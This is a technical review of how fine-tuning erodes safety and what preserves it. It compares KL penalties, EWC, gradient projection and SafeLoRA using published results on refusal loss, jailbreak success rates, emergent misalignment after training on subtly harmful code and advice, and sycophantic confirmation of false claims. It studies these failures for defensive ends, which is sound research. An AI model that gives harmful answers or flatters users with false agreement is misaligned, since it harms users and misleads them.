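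On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning did so when the new behaviour was far from anything the starting policy did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that minimizing KL(model ‖ target) barely disturbs old behaviour that is well separated from the new. The proof assumes a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone doesn't guarantee. Under supervised training, the model retains old behaviour only in proportion to that behaviour's share of the training data.

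### Where the prediction breaks down

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting (an R² of about 0.27). After GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B had a forward KL of 70.6 and no average loss on other tasks. In the supervised run described above, Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a forward KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. Any single upper limit on forward KL would misclassify at least one of these models.

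*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether larger KL goes with more forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It did after training on one dataset, KUP. After training on another, BioASQ, the correlation between KL and lost instruction-following ability was often negative. Each correlation used only six runs, so the BioASQ result is a reason to be cautious about the relation but does not refute it.

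Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence, chosen to be unfamiliar to it, and found that it still forgot earlier tasks badly. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. According to Luo and colleagues, the penalty fails because it measures KL on the current task's prompts, while the damage occurs on prompts from earlier tasks.

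Suppose training changes two weights by u and v. The outputs on the new task depend only on u + v, which has to reach 1. The logit for refusing a harmful request is 2.94 + 4(u − v), so the model refuses 95% of the time before training. The changes (u, v) = (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) have the same KL on the new task, but the first leaves the refusal rate at 95% and the second lowers it to 26%. A KL penalty can distinguish between them only if it includes harmful requests.

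Luo and colleagues prove a bound for KL measured on the old prompts. Let D be the forward KL per token, averaged over the old model's own replies, H the maximum reply length and B the range of the score. The average score can then change by at most

B √(HD/2)

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the KL of the whole reply. The score could be the refusal rate on prompts the model should refuse. With replies of 1,000 tokens and D = 0.0001, the refusal rate could change by up to 22 percentage points. If the first 20 tokens determine whether a reply is a refusal, and D has the same value over them, the limit is about 3 points.

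### Forgetting benchmarks are not safety tests

None of Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a model could keep its scores on all six and still stop refusing them. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets, but their main results average these with three other tasks. If the score on one safety dataset fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only 4. Low average forgetting is therefore weak evidence that safety training has survived. Safety also differs from most abilities because some users search for prompts that defeat it.

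### Penalizing changes in the weights

The simplest safeguard adds a Euclidean penalty on weight changes to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σ (θ_k − θ₀,k)²

where θ₀ is the original model. This penalizes every weight equally, whatever its effect on safe behaviour, and it depends on the units of the parameters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an established method against forgetting, gives each weight its own importance F_k:

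(λ/2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ₀,k)²

Luo and colleagues derive a penalty of this form from forward KL on the old prompts. They approximate the KL using the Fisher matrix and keep only its diagonal, so F_k is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to weight k. They average over the old model's own outputs, whereas they describe the original version of EWC as using fixed pairs of inputs and labels. In both versions, F_k depends on the prompts used, so a Fisher matrix estimated on mathematics questions may not identify the weights that matter for refusals.

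EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which can let old behaviour change more than the new task requires. Suppose two weights have importance 1 each, with off-diagonal entries of −0.9, so that their effects on old behaviour nearly cancel when both rise together. The new task requires raising the first weight by 1. Minimising the full-matrix penalty then raises the second by 0.9, for a local KL of 0.095. EWC's penalty counts that compensating change only as extra movement, so minimising it leaves the second weight unchanged, for a local KL of 0.5.

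Estimating F_k also takes extra computation. Luo and colleagues reduce this by marking the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalizing the absolute size of any further change to them. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization, is unrelated to Constrained Policy Optimization, though both are abbreviated CPO. They report less forgetting on models of three sizes, with almost no extra computation. The method assumes that weights that move more have greater Fisher importance, but adaptive optimizers weaken this link by evening out step sizes across weights.

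Other methods restrict the direction of weight changes instead of their size. Gradient projection removes the part of the task gradient g that lies along a, the gradient of the loss on safety examples:

g − (g·a / a·a) a

Suppose we remove from the task gradient g its component along the safety gradient a. To first order, a plain gradient step in the remaining direction doesn't change the safety loss. For g = (2, 0) and a = (1, 1), that direction is (1, −1). If an adaptive optimizer then shrinks the second component to a quarter, the step becomes proportional to (1, −0.25), which does change the safety loss. The same kind of mismatch arises when PCPO combines a natural-gradient step with Euclidean projection.

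SafeLoRA applies to LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. SafeLoRA projects these matrices onto directions computed from the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base. It can be applied after training, but it depends on that difference representing the behaviour one wants to protect.

Three studies use measures of harm to test safeguards, including gradient projection, SafeLoRA, activation distances and KL on several kinds of prompts. None tests EWC or a plain Euclidean weight penalty, so the case for those two rests on theory and on results about forgetting.

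### KL on the new task's own data

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. To study this, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, one subject at a time. They tested it on 24 general questions and used a language model to judge the replies.

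The KL penalty compared the model with its original version on the fine-tuning data, with a coefficient of 0.1. Another method, LDIFS, penalized squared Euclidean distance between the two models' internal activations on training examples. A third mixed in ordinary examples from a general dataset at a rate of 5%, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. The set chosen by probability excluded refusals.

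The table averages the results over the four subjects. The rate of harmful answers in the trained subject measures how well the model learned its training data, so a safeguard that doesn't interfere with learning leaves that rate unchanged. The last column gives accuracy on a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings.

| Safeguard | Harmful, general questions | Harmful, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions | Swapped arithmetic |
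|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| KL | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance on activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 33.9% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 35.7% |

KL removed over 90% of the general harm and gave the most coherent replies, but it roughly halved learning of the trained subject and prevented the model from learning swapped arithmetic. Distance on activations had almost no effect at the chosen strength. Selected examples protected the model slightly better than KL without measurably reducing learning. All figures come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

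A penalty on the training data opposes the changes that the new task requires, but the stated loss doesn't fully explain the complete failure on swapped arithmetic. Suppose the original model gives the correct one-token answer with probability one in a million. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy that minimizes the loss gives that answer about 69% of the time under reverse KL and 91% under forward KL. The complete failure may have occurred because the code scales the penalty differently from the formula, or because training stopped too early.

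The KL penalty interfered less with learning on more ordinary tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy was 44.6% with KL and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a smaller model, KL lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after only a little training without the penalty, so a later fine-tuning run could undo the protection.

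Harmless data can also weaken safety. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and compared six training objectives. They measured the success rates of five types of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Their KL penalty also used the task's prompts, but its coefficient was only 0.001. The table compares this penalty with supervised fine-tuning and with ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference loss.

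| Training data | Supervised | KL | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.5% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Engineering | 11.9% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Law | 12.3% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4% | 11.7% | 11.5% |

These figures are average jailbreak success rates over all training lengths, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.9 points. On mathematics, KL was clearly worse than supervised fine-tuning, and elsewhere it was about the same. The abstract nevertheless describes KL as substantially reducing vulnerability. That fits the results for one jailbreak, whose success rate rose more slowly under KL as training continued, but not the overall averages.

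KL did better on another measure of harm. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the models endorsed statements associated with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic personalities. Long supervised training increased these endorsements, while KL and ORPO produced no significant change. A model trained with a penalty on task prompts can therefore keep a stable persona even if the penalty doesn't protect its refusals against jailbreaks. The paper describes KL's gains on the new tasks as more conservative than those of other methods.

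Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. The preference methods, including ORPO, received unsafe replies as negative examples, so they had safety information that KL lacked. The printed KL objective also subtracts the divergence from a loss, which would reward moving away from the original model. This is probably a misprint, but confirming that would require checking the code.

### KL on separately chosen prompts

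A penalty can instead use prompts that represent the behaviour to be protected, which leaves the model freer to change on the new task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that had access to a small set of such examples. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep its other answers safe. They computed KL on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

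Simply adding these examples to the training data slightly reduced safety on general questions. Giving them more weight improved safety but weakened learning of the medical task. KL and DPO achieved the best combinations of safety and medical learning, and SafeLoRA did worse than the other methods. Every method still involved a trade-off between safety and medical learning, so KL on separate prompts reduced the harm to learning the new task but did not eliminate it.

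A KL penalty and added data can be almost the same method, so the large gap between their results needs explaining. Supervised training minimizes KL(data ‖ model), so training on replies sampled from the original model is a sampled version of a forward-KL penalty. Replies from another source pull the model towards that source instead. A KL penalty can also compare the whole next-token distribution at each position, which provides more information from the same 300 examples than using only the observed token. Kaczér and colleagues' results fit this account. When the original model wrote the replies to the randomly chosen prompts, incoherent answers fell from 18.5% to 14.5%, and general harm stayed about the same.

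In Azarbal and colleagues' other main experiment, the harm was sycophancy, measured as agreeing with a user's false claim when the model knew the right answer. They trained Gemma-2b-it on greatest common divisor problems in which users proposed only correct answers for the model to confirm. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. The protective examples showed the model correcting false claims about capital cities.

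Gradient projection gave the best balance of mathematical ability and resistance to sycophancy. A KL penalty and a penalty on changes in internal representations also looked promising. The representation penalty used the protective examples, whereas LDIFS used the training data, which may be one reason LDIFS failed. SafeLoRA again did poorly. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that its safety directions represent refusal but not resistance to sycophancy. With six seeds, the ranking of the better methods remained uncertain.

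The choice of examples mattered as much as the method. Examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, but examples about more distant subjects did not. In the medical experiment, a more varied safety dataset worked better than the original one when mixed into training.

Protection was uneven in a smaller experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. They taught a model to colour points by a rule that depended partly on a trigger word, such as "happy" or "table", then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions. Without protective examples, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly protected only that word, while using five words often helped other categories too. Words for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one being changed, were the hardest to protect.
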